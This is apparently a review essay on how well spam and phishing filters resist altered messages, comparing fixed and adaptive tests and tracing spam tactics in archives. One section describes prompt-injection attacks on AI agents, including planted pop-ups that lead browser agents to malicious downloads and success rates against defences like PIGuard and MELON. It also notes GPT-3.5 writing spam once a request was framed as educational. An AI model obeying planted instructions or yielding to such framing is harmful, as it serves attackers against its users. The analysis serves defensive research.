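| Look-alike digit or symbol | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
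| Word substitution | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Letters from other scripts | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
| Reversed text direction | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

The model trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the fully trained one on the five visible attacks it wasn't trained on, and did slightly better on two of them. Salman and colleagues call this near-perfect generalisation. That seems a bit generous, since the original BERT, which had seen no deliberately altered spam, was already within 4.6 points of the fully trained model on all five, leaving little to learn. On inserted spaces, where that gap was largest, training on two attacks closed only half of it.

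Spam containing letters from other scripts is the best test of this, because the original BERT caught only 41.3% of it. The model trained on two attacks caught 19.8 percentage points less of this spam than the fully trained model. It missed about one message in five, compared with one in 200 after full training. The partial training still achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement without any examples of the attack. The proportion was the same for reversed text, although phones didn't receive those messages intact. Training on two attacks therefore gave some protection against very different ones, but too little to stop a spammer who switched.

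The researchers conclude that adversarial training protects within a class of attacks and much less well outside it. Their own classes don't quite fit this. The model had trained on invisible characters, which are an encoding-level change, but it was still weak against look-alike letters, which are another. The researchers' explanation is that only the look-alike attack replaces Latin letters with letters from another script. This is plausible, because an invisible character leaves every Latin letter of "prize" in place, and BERT's standard text preparation strips out many such characters anyway. A Cyrillic letter stays in the word and breaks it into fragments that are rare in English text.

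So these two changes belong in separate families for BERT, but not for the support vector machine. The support vector machine only counts words, and it caught 13.3% of the spam under each of the three encoding-level attacks.

Two other results in the table are odd. BERT trained on all the attacks did slightly worse against invisible characters than BERT with no adversarial training, and 4.1 points worse than BERT trained on two attacks. Salman and colleagues don't explain these differences, which may be due to chance, since they report only one result per model.

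The fully trained BERT also caught more spam with an inserted letter (99.7%) than unaltered spam (97.9%). This suggests that it learned to treat damaged words as a sign of spam, which makes sense because every damaged message in the added examples was spam. But legitimate messages can contain typing errors too. The false positive rate of 0.82% was measured on legitimate messages as their senders wrote them. The researchers also define a false positive rate for altered legitimate messages, but their tables don't include it.

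### How much the test says about synonyms

Synonyms hardly worked on BERT in this experiment. Even before any adversarial training, it caught 97.2% of the spam with substituted words. Full training raised that to 98.9% and training on two attacks to 99.2%, a gain of between five and eight messages. Spammers could evade BERT by using letters from other scripts instead. This differs from the usual account, in which a filter trained on misspellings remains vulnerable to synonyms.

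The word-substitution results don't show that BERT is safe from synonyms. The researchers class word substitution with the character attacks, and their rules allow at most one changed character per keyword. Almost no synonym could meet that limit, and they don't explain how they reconciled the two. The attack also picks replacements that lie close to the original word in a numerical map of word use, and these aren't always synonyms. But the substitutions weren't trivial, because they cut the support vector machine's catch rate from 76.8% to 13.5%.

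A more serious problem is that the researchers tested the retrained models on altered messages they had generated earlier, instead of attacking those models afresh. This is a common weakness of fixed tests. The messages don't seem to have targeted some of the other filters either. One publicly available BERT model caught 78.3% of the unaltered spam but 89.0% of the spam with inserted letters, and an attack that searched for messages this model misses could not have raised its catch rate. The 98.9% is therefore the catch rate against a spammer who hasn't noticed the retraining and so isn't looking for synonyms that the retrained model misses.

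Salman and colleagues say they altered 300 spam messages drawn at random from the 5,000 in the test set. But several of their percentages, such as 84.95%, can't be a share of 300 messages, while most would fit a set of 392. The sample also doesn't look random. The support vector machine caught 90.5% of the 5,000 messages but only 76.8% of the sample, while a public RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) caught 68.2% of the 5,000 and 99.7% of the sample.

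The paper also contradicts itself about whether the spam for full adversarial training came from the training set or the test set. If it came from the test set, the fully trained model may have been tested on some of the messages it was trained on, and the true gap on look-alike letters would be smaller than 19.8 points. So large a gap probably wouldn't disappear, but differences of one or two points in these tables mean very little.

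Older tests give mixed evidence on synonyms. In *Using BERT Encoding to Tackle the Mad-lib Attack in SMS Spam Detection*, Rojas-Galeano (2021) used a standard collection of 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam. He tried to replace five or ten randomly chosen words in each held-out message with synonyms from an online dictionary. Many words had no listed synonym, so the two attacks replaced only 1.82 and 3.34 words per message on average. A classifier that used BERT's numerical representation of each message caught 94.4% of the unaltered spam and 93.0% after the ten-word attack.

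That result is encouraging, but the attack was weak. It chose words without feedback from the filter, and some of the output was nonsense, such as "digital-analog converter cartridge" for "Digital Camera". Rojas–Galeano also altered the legitimate messages, which gives rare evidence on how often a filter wrongly marks such messages as spam. The paper's figures imply that this false positive rate rose from about 1.2% to 2.6%.

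The comparison with word-count filters in the same paper is much less useful. Rojas–Galeano reports that their performance dropped to chance under the attack. However, synonyms didn't cause the drop, because the filters had already failed on the unaltered held-out messages, where one caught 21.5% of the spam and the other 0.3%. Both had caught more than 88% in the ordinary test. Rojas–Galeano attributes the failure to unfamiliar words, but the held-out messages were a random fifth of the same collection, so a mistake in encoding them seems more likely.

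*An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (Salman, Ikram and Kaafar, 2022) tested stronger attacks than the 2026 study and found larger drops in BERT's catch rate. On 225 spam messages, the rate fell from 89.8% to 77.8% when a commercial paraphrasing tool restructured the sentences and synonyms replaced the spam keywords. It fell to 69.8% with random letter changes, and to 24.9% with spaces between the letters of the keywords, as in "p a y m e n t". In the 2026 study, BERT still caught 94.1% after a single space was inserted. The two studies also used different data and trained models.

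### Letting several filters vote

If each filter has different weaknesses, a message that gets past one may not get past another. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied when a text that fools one model also fools a second. According to Salman and colleagues, they found that differences in how the models split text into tokens matter most, followed by differences in architecture. The public spam models fit this pattern. A RoBERTa model caught 17.6% of the spam with invisible characters, while a DistilBERT model from the same developer caught 91.3%.

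Salman and colleagues therefore combined filters into ensembles, using three voting rules. The "minority" rule blocks a message if at least one filter votes spam, the "majority" rule if more than half do, and the "consensus" rule only if all do. Their preferred ensemble, the "hybrid", consists of the BERT trained on two attacks, fastText (a fast classifier that uses word fragments) and an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads words in order). The table shows percentages, with dashes where the paper gives no false positive rate.

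| Filter and voting rule | Unaltered spam caught | Word substitution caught | Other-script letters caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on two attacks, alone | 99.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | – |
| BERT trained on all attacks, alone | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 0.82 |
| Original BERT, fastText and LSTM, minority | 99.7 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 2.86 |
| Hybrid, minority | 99.7 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 2.94 |
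| Hybrid, majority | 99.2 | 90.7 | 48.6 | – |
| Hybrid, consensus | 92.3 | 55.1 | 20.6 | – |
| All seven of the researchers' own filters, minority | 99.7 | 98.5 | 85.0 | 11.36 |
| All seven of the researchers' own filters, majority | 89.0 | 35.2 | 17.6 | – |

The hybrid with the minority rule caught 88.6% of the spam with letters from other scripts, 8.9 percentage points more than its BERT member alone. (The 88.6% is from the paper's table; its text gives 91.42%.) The extra filters did not help against word substitution. The majority and consensus rules made detection much worse, because fastText and the LSTM are weaker than BERT against most alterations and could outvote it. Adding more weak filters weakened the majority rule further.

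The minority rule has the opposite problem, since every filter's false alarms count. The hybrid wrongly blocked 2.94% of legitimate messages, more than three times the rate of the fully trained BERT. If 5% of incoming messages were spam, more than a third of the messages the hybrid flagged would be legitimate, compared with one in seven for the BERT. The BERT also caught more of the spam with letters from other scripts, so an operator who already knows about an attack does better to train on it than to rely on the ensemble. The ensemble makes sense only to protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and using it means blocking more legitimate messages.

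Larger ensembles don't seem worthwhile. Going from three of the researchers' own filters to all seven raised the catch rate on look-alike letters by 1.6 percentage points but roughly quadrupled the false positive rate, to 11.36%. The 11.36% figure can't be right if the filters are the same ones the researchers tested individually. Under the minority rule, an ensemble can't block more legitimate messages than its members block in total, and the seven individual rates add up to only 6.4%. Either some of the filters differed between the two tests or one of the tables contains an error.

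Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or consensus rule for bank messages and one-time passcodes, where a false positive can lock someone out of an account. They say these rules often bring false positives close to zero, but give no table of results. The claim is sound for consensus, which can't block more legitimate messages than the member that blocks the fewest. However, the hybrid under the majority rule missed more than half of the spam with letters from other scripts, so an operator who follows this advice loses most of the protection the ensemble was meant to provide.

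These tests also overstate the ensembles' robustness, as with the retrained BERT, because the attacks didn't target the combination. Yuan and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose a set of models, and texts crafted against that set fool almost all existing models. A spammer who can send test messages doesn't need to know how many filters the ensemble combines, because it returns a single verdict.

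### Language models as filters

Large language models were trained on far more varied text than BERT, including many misspellings. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on the same message collection and nine kinds of attack. They first asked each model for a one-word verdict without examples. They then fine-tuned (further trained) three of the open models on the ordinary training messages. The table shows percentages for some of the models.

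| Model | Unaltered spam caught | Word substitution caught | Invisible characters caught | Other-script letters caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 96.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 52.56 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 89.3 | 92.9 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 0.04 |
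| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 0.96 |

Salman and Basta find most of the models robust, but the catch rates are meaningful only alongside the false positives. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B flagged more than half of all legitimate messages, and a filter that flags so much will catch most spam however the sender alters it. GPT-4 is far more impressive because it combined high catch rates with almost no false positives. But with no examples it caught only 85.7% of the 5,000 spam messages in the main test, so the smaller set used for the attacks was probably unusually easy for it.

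Fine-tuned Mixtral gives the cleanest comparison, because its catch rate was about the same on both sets. It caught 97.4% of the spam with letters from other scripts, while the original BERT, which was also trained on the collection's ordinary messages, caught 41.3%. Mixtral's fine-tuning included no deliberately altered spam, so its resistance must come largely from what it learned before it was trained to detect spam, and depends less on the defender's guess about the next attack. Such resistance isn't guaranteed, since invisible characters lowered DeepSeek's catch rate by 7.7 points.

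Changing individual words may no longer be the obvious tactic against filters like these. The spam that the language models missed tended to lack typical scam vocabulary or to imitate routine messages. Llama 2 70B, although quick to flag messages as spam, accepted a fake Chase Bank password-reset notice that asked the recipient to call immediately. A spammer could learn from such successes and rewrite the whole message, which none of the nine attacks does.

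An operator can adapt a language model to new wording without retraining it, by putting recent examples in its instructions. Salman and Basta fine-tuned Mixtral on a message collection published in 2012 and tested it on spam from 2020 to 2023. It caught 81.1% of the spam, and 92.8% after they added five recent spam messages to the instructions, while false positives rose from 0.3% to 0.5%. A support vector machine trained on the same old collection caught 7.2%. The choice of examples matters, though. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten randomly chosen spam messages, its catch rate on the main test fell from 85.7% to 74.9%.

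## Why a fixed test set can overstate robustness

Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam with character perturbations and 60% of spam with word substitutions, and a benchmark contains 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The filter's overall catch rate on the benchmark is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If a sender uses only word substitutions, the filter catches 60% of the messages, so 400 of every 1,000 get through instead of the 120 an operator would expect from the benchmark.

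Suppose a filter caught only 50% of misspelled spam before its operator installed a normaliser. Misspelling was then the better tactic, so most of the spam that researchers collected was misspelled. These numbers are invented, but a benchmark could easily end up with such a mix. On that benchmark, the normaliser raises the catch rate from 52% to 88%, a gain of 36 points. Against a sender who always uses whichever tactic works better, it raises the rate from 50% to 60%, a gain of only 10 points, because the sender switches tactics once the normaliser is installed. If the senders of half the misspelled spam switch and the rest carry on as before, the catch rate is 74%.

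### The argument and its weak points

The benchmark overstates robustness in this way only if four conditions hold, each of which is open to dispute: the testers chose the attacks before the defence existed, real senders find out what the filter blocks, they have the means to switch tactics, and the defence works less well against the tactic they switch to.

An old collection of attacks can still be broad. The invented benchmark already contained word substitutions, but the average hid the 60% result, which is a reason to report each perturbation family separately. Separate figures still miss tactics that nobody thought to include and attacks designed for the particular defence. A bad result on old attacks is more informative than a good one, because a filter that misses readable, deliverable spam has failed however old the tactic is.

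A sender needs far less information to choose between two families than to find one good evasion, which took Lowd and Meek's attacker thousands of test messages. Senders don't usually get a notice when a filter puts a message in the spam folder, but they can check by posting messages to their own test accounts. If a sender posts ten misspelled messages and ten with synonyms, and the filter has the catch rates above, more synonym messages than misspelled ones will reach the inbox about 96% of the time. This assumes that the verdicts are independent and the test accounts have the same filter as the real targets. Neither assumption is guaranteed, but a misleading result or two would only delay the switch.

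A better objection is that synonyms may earn the spammer less or take more work to write. They can weaken a sales pitch, and some words have no synonym. But at catch rates of 95% for misspellings and 60% for synonyms, synonyms get eight times as many messages delivered. Ignoring the effort of writing them, switching is more profitable unless a delivered message with synonyms earns less than an eighth of what a misspelled one earns. Most messages with synonyms probably earn more than that, but a fake bank notice that can't name the bank may not. Writing them has also become easier. Hotoğlu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused a plain request for spam emails but wrote them when the prompt said they were for educational purposes. If synonyms still earn too little or take too much work, the spammer will keep misspelling words or give up, and the 60% catch rate will matter little in practice.

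Whether the defence covers the alternative less well depends on the filter. The BERT that Salman and colleagues trained on two attacks was weak against letters from other scripts but not against word substitution, so a benchmark of misspellings would have overstated its robustness only to the former. A fixed test can overstate robustness, but finding out whether it does, and by how much, requires testing the alternatives.

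### What two fixed tests of spam and phishing filters measured

Hotoğlu and colleagues ran one of the broadest fixed tests, with six neural filters, three public email collections and attacks ranging from single letters to whole messages. The table gives their results on the Enron collection. The synonym and letter attacks targeted the words most typical of spam according to an LSTM filter, which made up 3% of the collection. The "dense" filter is a simple neural network, the CNN detects short word patterns, and the attention model is an LSTM that gives extra weight to important words. The transformer has an architecture like BERT's but was not pretrained on general text.

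| Filter | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, synonyms (%) | Accuracy, inserted letters (%) | Spam caught, inserted letters (%) | Accuracy, AI-written mail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 45.6 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 57.2 | 32.2 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Attention | 99.1 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 58.3 | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 39.6 |
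| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 26.7 | 71.0 |

Accuracy understates the effect of the letter attack because about half of the test messages were legitimate, and the filters still classified nearly all of those correctly. DistilBERT missed 2,379 of 3,247 spam messages. The paper lists these as false positives, but its explanation makes clear that they are spam the filter let through. The catch rates in the table count them as missed spam.

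The AI-written mail raises a similar problem. GPT-3.5 wrote 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, and Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute the filters' low scores partly to missed spam. But if the columns mean the same as in their other tables, the five filters other than DistilBERT caught 57% to 86% of the spam and wrongly flagged more than 92% of the legitimate messages. DistilBERT wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate messages but caught 44% of the spam. On this reading, most of the filters failed because they classified modern office email as spam. That would be a serious fault in a filter trained on Enron's old mail, but it has little to do with evasion.

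The same study contains good evidence that a test's severity depends on how well the attacker chooses which words to change. The researchers also chose words by replacing each one in turn and measuring how much the LSTM's prediction changed. When they inserted letters into the words chosen this way, the LSTM's accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 64.4% in the table for the same filter, messages and type of edit. A developer who had tried only the weaker attack would have concluded that inserted letters were almost harmless.

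The test doesn't show how a sender would respond to a defence, because it didn't include one. Suppose an operator gave DistilBERT a perfect spelling corrector, so that it caught misspelled spam as often as unaltered spam, 95.0% of the time. That figure would overstate robustness only modestly, because the filter would still catch 89.5% of spam from a sender who switched to synonyms. But many of the targeted words had no synonym, so the synonym attack changed few words, and a person rewriting the message by hand could probably evade the filter more often. The attack budgets also differed between collections. The researchers changed only 0.3% of the words in the much larger TREC 2007 collection, so the lower success there doesn't mean that filters trained on it are more robust.

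In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (July 2026), Ahmed and Pourmoafi combined six public datasets into one of 82,255 emails. They trained DistilBERT and a logistic regression filter, which adds up weighted word frequencies, and tested both on three kinds of mail.

| Result (%) | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary mail | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Accuracy, altered mail | 64.0 | 63.6 |
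| Phishing caught, ordinary mail | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Phishing caught, computer-generated mail | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Phishing caught, altered mail | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Legitimate mail wrongly flagged, ordinary mail | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Legitimate mail wrongly flagged, altered mail | 69.6 | 75.9 |

Accuracy fell about 35 points from 99%, but most of the errors were false alarms. DistilBERT missed 15 of the 163 altered phishing messages and wrongly flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate ones. A phisher gains nothing by making other people's legitimate mail look suspicious, so the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how easily phishing gets through. Both filters even caught a slightly larger share of the altered phishing than of the 5,000 computer-generated phishing messages, which nobody had altered to evade a filter. The drop may therefore come largely from testing on mail from a different source. Separating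 the effect of the alterations from the effect of the new source would require testing the filters on the original versions of the same 275 messages.

The test also doesn't include an attacker who switches tactics in response to a filter, although Ahmed and Pourmoafi call their threat model a realistic approximation of how phishing authors iterate against filters. Other researchers had produced the altered messages by 2023, using four standard attack programs that change characters or words, so nobody could have aimed them at these two filters. Ahmed and Pourmoafi also don't break the results down by attack program, so an operator can't tell which tactic would work best for a phisher to try next. They are rightly cautious about small differences, because one message changes the accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

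### Gaps measured in defences against prompt injection

Researchers have compared fixed and adaptive attacks more directly in tests of prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. Several of the defences are text classifiers built on BERT-like models, much like a neural spam filter.

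In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers out of a model). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The main automated attack on prompt-injection defences used one language model to propose wordings and another to score the results, with up to 800 attempts per case.

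*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences with five fixed and six adaptive attacks. For each defence, it compared the most successful attack of each type. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for these fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Over two models, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points.

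The newest of the three studies, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), concerns agents that browse websites. The researchers placed pop-ups with ordinary-looking requests on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up had a button that led to a malicious download, login form or permission page. A language model then revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence, and the researchers ran the resulting page three more times.

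The table shows attack success rates in percent for some of the defences.

| Test | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30 | 100 |
| | PromptGuard (text classifier) | 26 | 94 |
| | PIGuard (text classifier) | 0 | 71 |
| Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini | None | 0 | 75 |
| | PIGuard | 0 | 49 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | None | 46.2 | 57.5 |
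| | Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| | PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, browser agent | WARD-2B (page classifier) | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| | DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| | SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 |

The gap tends to be large where the fixed attack fails and small where it already succeeds, partly because an attack that works 87% of the time can gain at most 13 points. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gap was under 8 points for 17 of the 21 combinations of agent and defence, and in nearly all of those 17 the fixed pages already worked at least 87% of the time. A low success rate doesn't guarantee a large gap, though. Sandwiching left the attacker plenty of room for improvement, but the best adaptive attack gained only two points.

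The gaps also partly reflect the strength of the attacks, not just adaptation. Attack success against GPT-5 Mini rose from 0% with the fixed text to 75% with the automated search, even without a defence, so the search was simply a much stronger attack. He and colleagues found a gap of 11 points on their undefended model, more than half the average gap for the defended versions. They also tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they selected because a fixed attack had already succeeded on them without a defence. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been too expensive, but running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would have made the comparison much fairer.

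A test of a defence called MELON comes closest to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A spammer who notices only that misspelled messages no longer get through would presumably gain less than one who has read the filter's design.

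Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. In tests by He and colleagues, PIGuard did far better than sandwiching against fixed attacks, with a worst-case attack success rate of 5.7% compared with 25.5%, but far worse against adaptive attacks, at 50.0% compared with 27.5%. An operator choosing which product to buy may care more about this reversal than about the exact success rates.

Results on two fixed tests can differ as much as results on a fixed test and an adaptive one. Zhang and colleagues also ran their defences on an older set of pop-ups that state the malicious request openly. With WARD-2B, the browser agent completed the attack 0% of the time on the older pages, compared with 87.0% on the new pages before any adaptation. A spam filter's developer could see a similar gap after replacing a benchmark of crude misspellings with one of well-written synonyms, even without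 simulating an attacker.

Adding the newest attacks to the training data isn't enough to make a model robust. When He and colleagues trained a model on attacks generated by an adaptive program, the success rate of one attack family left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The program had kept producing variations on two successful templates, so the model learned to recognize those. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which reduced the attack success rate to 0% but raised the share of harmless pop-ups flagged in the browser agent's view from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 0% is still a result on fixed pages, since they report no new search for attacks against the retrained detector.

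Some of this applies to spam filters. A content filter trained on known alterations is in much the same position as PIGuard or PromptGuard, so a high catch rate on familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will catch unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, testing only on familiar attacks may rank spam filters wrongly.

The sizes of these gaps don't carry over from prompt injection to spam. A prompt injection only has to work on a machine, while spam has to get past a machine and then persuade a person. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, and its failed attempts used only computing time. Spammers usually learn at most whether a message arrived, and failed attempts can get their address or link blacklisted. Filters that check links and senders also have evidence that rewording a message can't remove.

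Success also means something different in spam filtering. The automated search counted a case as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues held for human attackers, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one model from 11.1% to 0.4%, yet the contestants still defeated it. The operator of a spam filter would be very happy to cut delivered spam by that much. But rare successes still matter, because a spammer who finds one wording that works can send it to a million people before the filter starts blocking it.

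### When a fixed test makes a filter look too weak

A test counts an altered message that gets past the filter as missed spam, even if the alteration has destroyed the message's purpose. In one attack, Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced the most suspicious words with a marker for an unknown word, and DistilBERT caught only 8.4% of the spam. The prize message might then read "Claim your xqv xqv today", which is unlikely to make the spammer any money. The researchers acknowledge that it's hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Some altered messages also can't be delivered properly. The reversed text in Salman and colleagues' tests didn't reach phones intact. Removing unreadable and undeliverable messages from a benchmark could raise a filter's measured catch rate even if the filter hasn't changed.

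A simulated attacker may also have more access than a real one. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran five published attacks using only the filter's pass-or-block verdicts. On the SpamAssassin email collection, the best attack got 2.2% of messages past a BERT filter, averaging 4,336 queries per message. On Enron, the best got 1.4% through with 2,955 queries. The same attacks did much better on some other tasks, and one got up to 85% of messages past a hate speech detector.

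Chen and colleagues then wrote a simpler attack based on tricks that real users try. It adds harmless words and then makes random changes to the remaining words, such as inserting a space or swapping two letters. The attack got 6.5% of the Enron spam past the filter with an average of 57 queries, but only 1.1% of the SpamAssassin spam. It needed far fewer queries than the more sophisticated methods, and it also worked better than they did on Enron.

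Even so, the filter tested by Chen and colleagues blocked at least 93.5% of the spam in every test, while DistilBERT missed 73% of the Enron spam when Hotoğlu and colleagues inserted letters. The attacker's access to a filter explains only part of that difference. The two studies also trained different models and prepared the text differently, and the letter insertions were much heavier. Hotoğlu and colleagues took their word scores from a single LSTM filter, even when they attacked the other five. A spammer could train a similar filter on public spam, so this kind of access is more realistic than it sounds. Chen and colleagues' attacks may have been too restricted, because they started from scratch on every message, whereas a spammer can reuse what worked before.

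How much access to give the attacker depends on what the tester wants to know. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has large computing resources, because they want to find out whether an attacker can break a defence at all, however hard that is. For a spam operator, the difficulty often matters most, since a sender who needs thousands of attempts per message will probably lose money.

Human ratings suggest that even the low success rates may be too high. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 2, how well altered messages kept their original purpose. Of the five attacks, the one most successful on both spam collections replaces whole words. Its messages averaged 0.45 for fake reviews and 0.35 for abusive comments. An attack that changed only characters scored 2.00 for the reviews and between 1.03 and 1.45 for the comments, depending on its settings. Nobody rated the altered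 spam, because too few messages got past the filter for a reliable score.

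## What spam archives and recent campaigns show about switching

Researchers designed the attacks in most of the tests so far. Archives of real spam, some going back to 1998, show what senders did after filters learned to detect a trick. Many tricks faded and some spread, but it's often hard to tell how much filters contributed to either change.

In Fawcett's account of the early years, spammers' tricks look like a series of responses to filters. At first, spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which email programs could easily block. Once filters also scanned the body for words such as "viagra", senders broke the words up with punctuation, or with HTML code that the recipient's email program doesn't display. Some filters then removed this clutter before analyzing the message and counted it as evidence of spam. Senders who knew that filters were weighing individual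 words also added common English words and nonsense. Fawcett doesn't date these steps, and by 2003 character perturbations and word insertion were in use at once, so his account isn't enough to conclude that senders switched from one to the other.

### Tactics that die out and tactics that persist

Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tried to measure such changes with SpamAssassin, whose rules each test for one feature of a message, such as a disguised drug name or an impossible date. They ran 495 rules on an archive averaging about 39,000 spam messages a month and tracked the share of each month's spam that matched each rule.

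The study sorted the features into three groups. In the "extinction" group, a feature's share fell to zero or nearly zero during the study period. In the "co-existence" group, spammers were still using the feature at the end, even though the filter had a rule for it. The "complex" group contained features that mixed these patterns or fluctuated a lot.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam messages received between July 2003 and August 2007. About 60% came from a personal mail server and the rest from a server for schools with roughly 3,000 users. The table shows how many rules fell into each group.

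| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existence | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

In Irwin and Friedman's comparison, the share of extinct features hardly changed, while the share of co-existing ones more than doubled. This doesn't support their suggestion that every feature eventually tends toward extinction and that a longer period shows this more clearly. The two studies are also difficult to compare, because Pu and Webb didn't publish their exact sorting method and the replication used a newer version of SpamAssassin that kept only 383 of the previous version's 795 rules.

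The replication's definitions also cause problems. A feature gained points for each month it appeared and lost points for each month it didn't, with recent months counting far more. A feature missing from the final month could not count as co-existing. A feature that never appeared could therefore count as extinct, and one that fell from 30% of spam to a trace could count as co-existing. Chance also affects the classification, because an average month had only 3,385 messages. A trick used in one message in 5,000 has about an even chance of being absent from a month that size.

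About half of the features died out in each study, but neither count measures how spammers respond to a filter. Measuring that response requires knowing when the filter began to detect each feature.

### Six releases of SpamAssassin

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, published between October 2002 and June 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages collected between 1998 and early 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for real mail, so the archive contains what spammers sent, whether or not a filter would have stopped it. The researchers switched off blacklists and other outside information because they couldn't always reconstruct it for earlier years.

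For each release, Guerra and colleagues counted how many of its new rules the average message matched. The count peaked around the year the release came out and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which had been out for just eight months when the data ended. The count for the 2002 rules fell more slowly than the others. They conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and at least cut back on them.

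Most individual features also became rarer once a release had a rule for them, but some became more common. The table gives examples of both from the paper.

| Feature | Year of the first rule | Share of spam before (%) | Share of spam after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23 | 4 |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19 | 6 |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13 | 1 |
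| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23 | 1 |
| Message contains only HTML | 2003 | 28 | 18 |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1 | 5 |
| Sending computer appears to have a temporary internet address | 2004 | 1 | 7 |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1 | 8 |

The paper lists the first five features as becoming extinct, though one was still found in 18% of spam. Several of the features that nearly vanished were careless mistakes. A spammer loses nothing by writing a valid date and has no reason to keep sending an invalid one once a filter looks for it.

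Five of the ten features that the paper lists as persisting concern the greeting a sending computer gives to the receiving mail server. Spammers had been moving to networks of hijacked computers, and an ordinary home computer is hard to pass off as a company's mail server. The growth of these networks could have made the features more common even if every filter detected them. A spammer may tolerate a feature that gets some messages blocked if removing it would mean giving up a cheap way to send.

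Few of these features involve the wording of the message. The two cases closest to character and encoding-level perturbations point in opposite directions.

HTML obfuscation, which uses invisible code to break up words, surged in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb credited the decline to filters. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules for it first appeared in the June 2004 release, which they take as support for that explanation. But the decline had begun about six months earlier, so that release can't have started it. Other filters may have started it, since Fawcett was already describing in 2003 filters that removed such code, and a spammer who wrote to millions of people would have encountered many filters besides SpamAssassin.

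Email standards don't allow some characters in a subject line unless they are encoded. SpamAssassin had a rule for these illegal characters from 2003. The share of spam using them dipped at first, then rose from 1% to 5%, and declined only after 2008. Pu and Webb suspected that some outside condition kept the tactic in use. The characters may not always have been a tactic, since badly written software can also produce them when someone types a subject line in Russian or Chinese.

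### Why timing doesn't prove cause

SpamAssassin's developers write rules for spam they have already seen. For each message, Guerra and colleagues checked which release had the most matching rules. By that measure, every release after the first did best on spam from the year before it came out. They also found that the developers mainly targeted kinds of spam that had grown to at least a tenth of the total.

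A rule written when a trick becomes common will often precede a decline, whether or not the rule has any effect. Suppose every trick spreads for a year and then fades for a year because spammers get bored or start selling something else. The trick will fade soon after developers write the rule, and it will look as if the rule worked. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would compare tricks that got a rule with equally common tricks that didn't.

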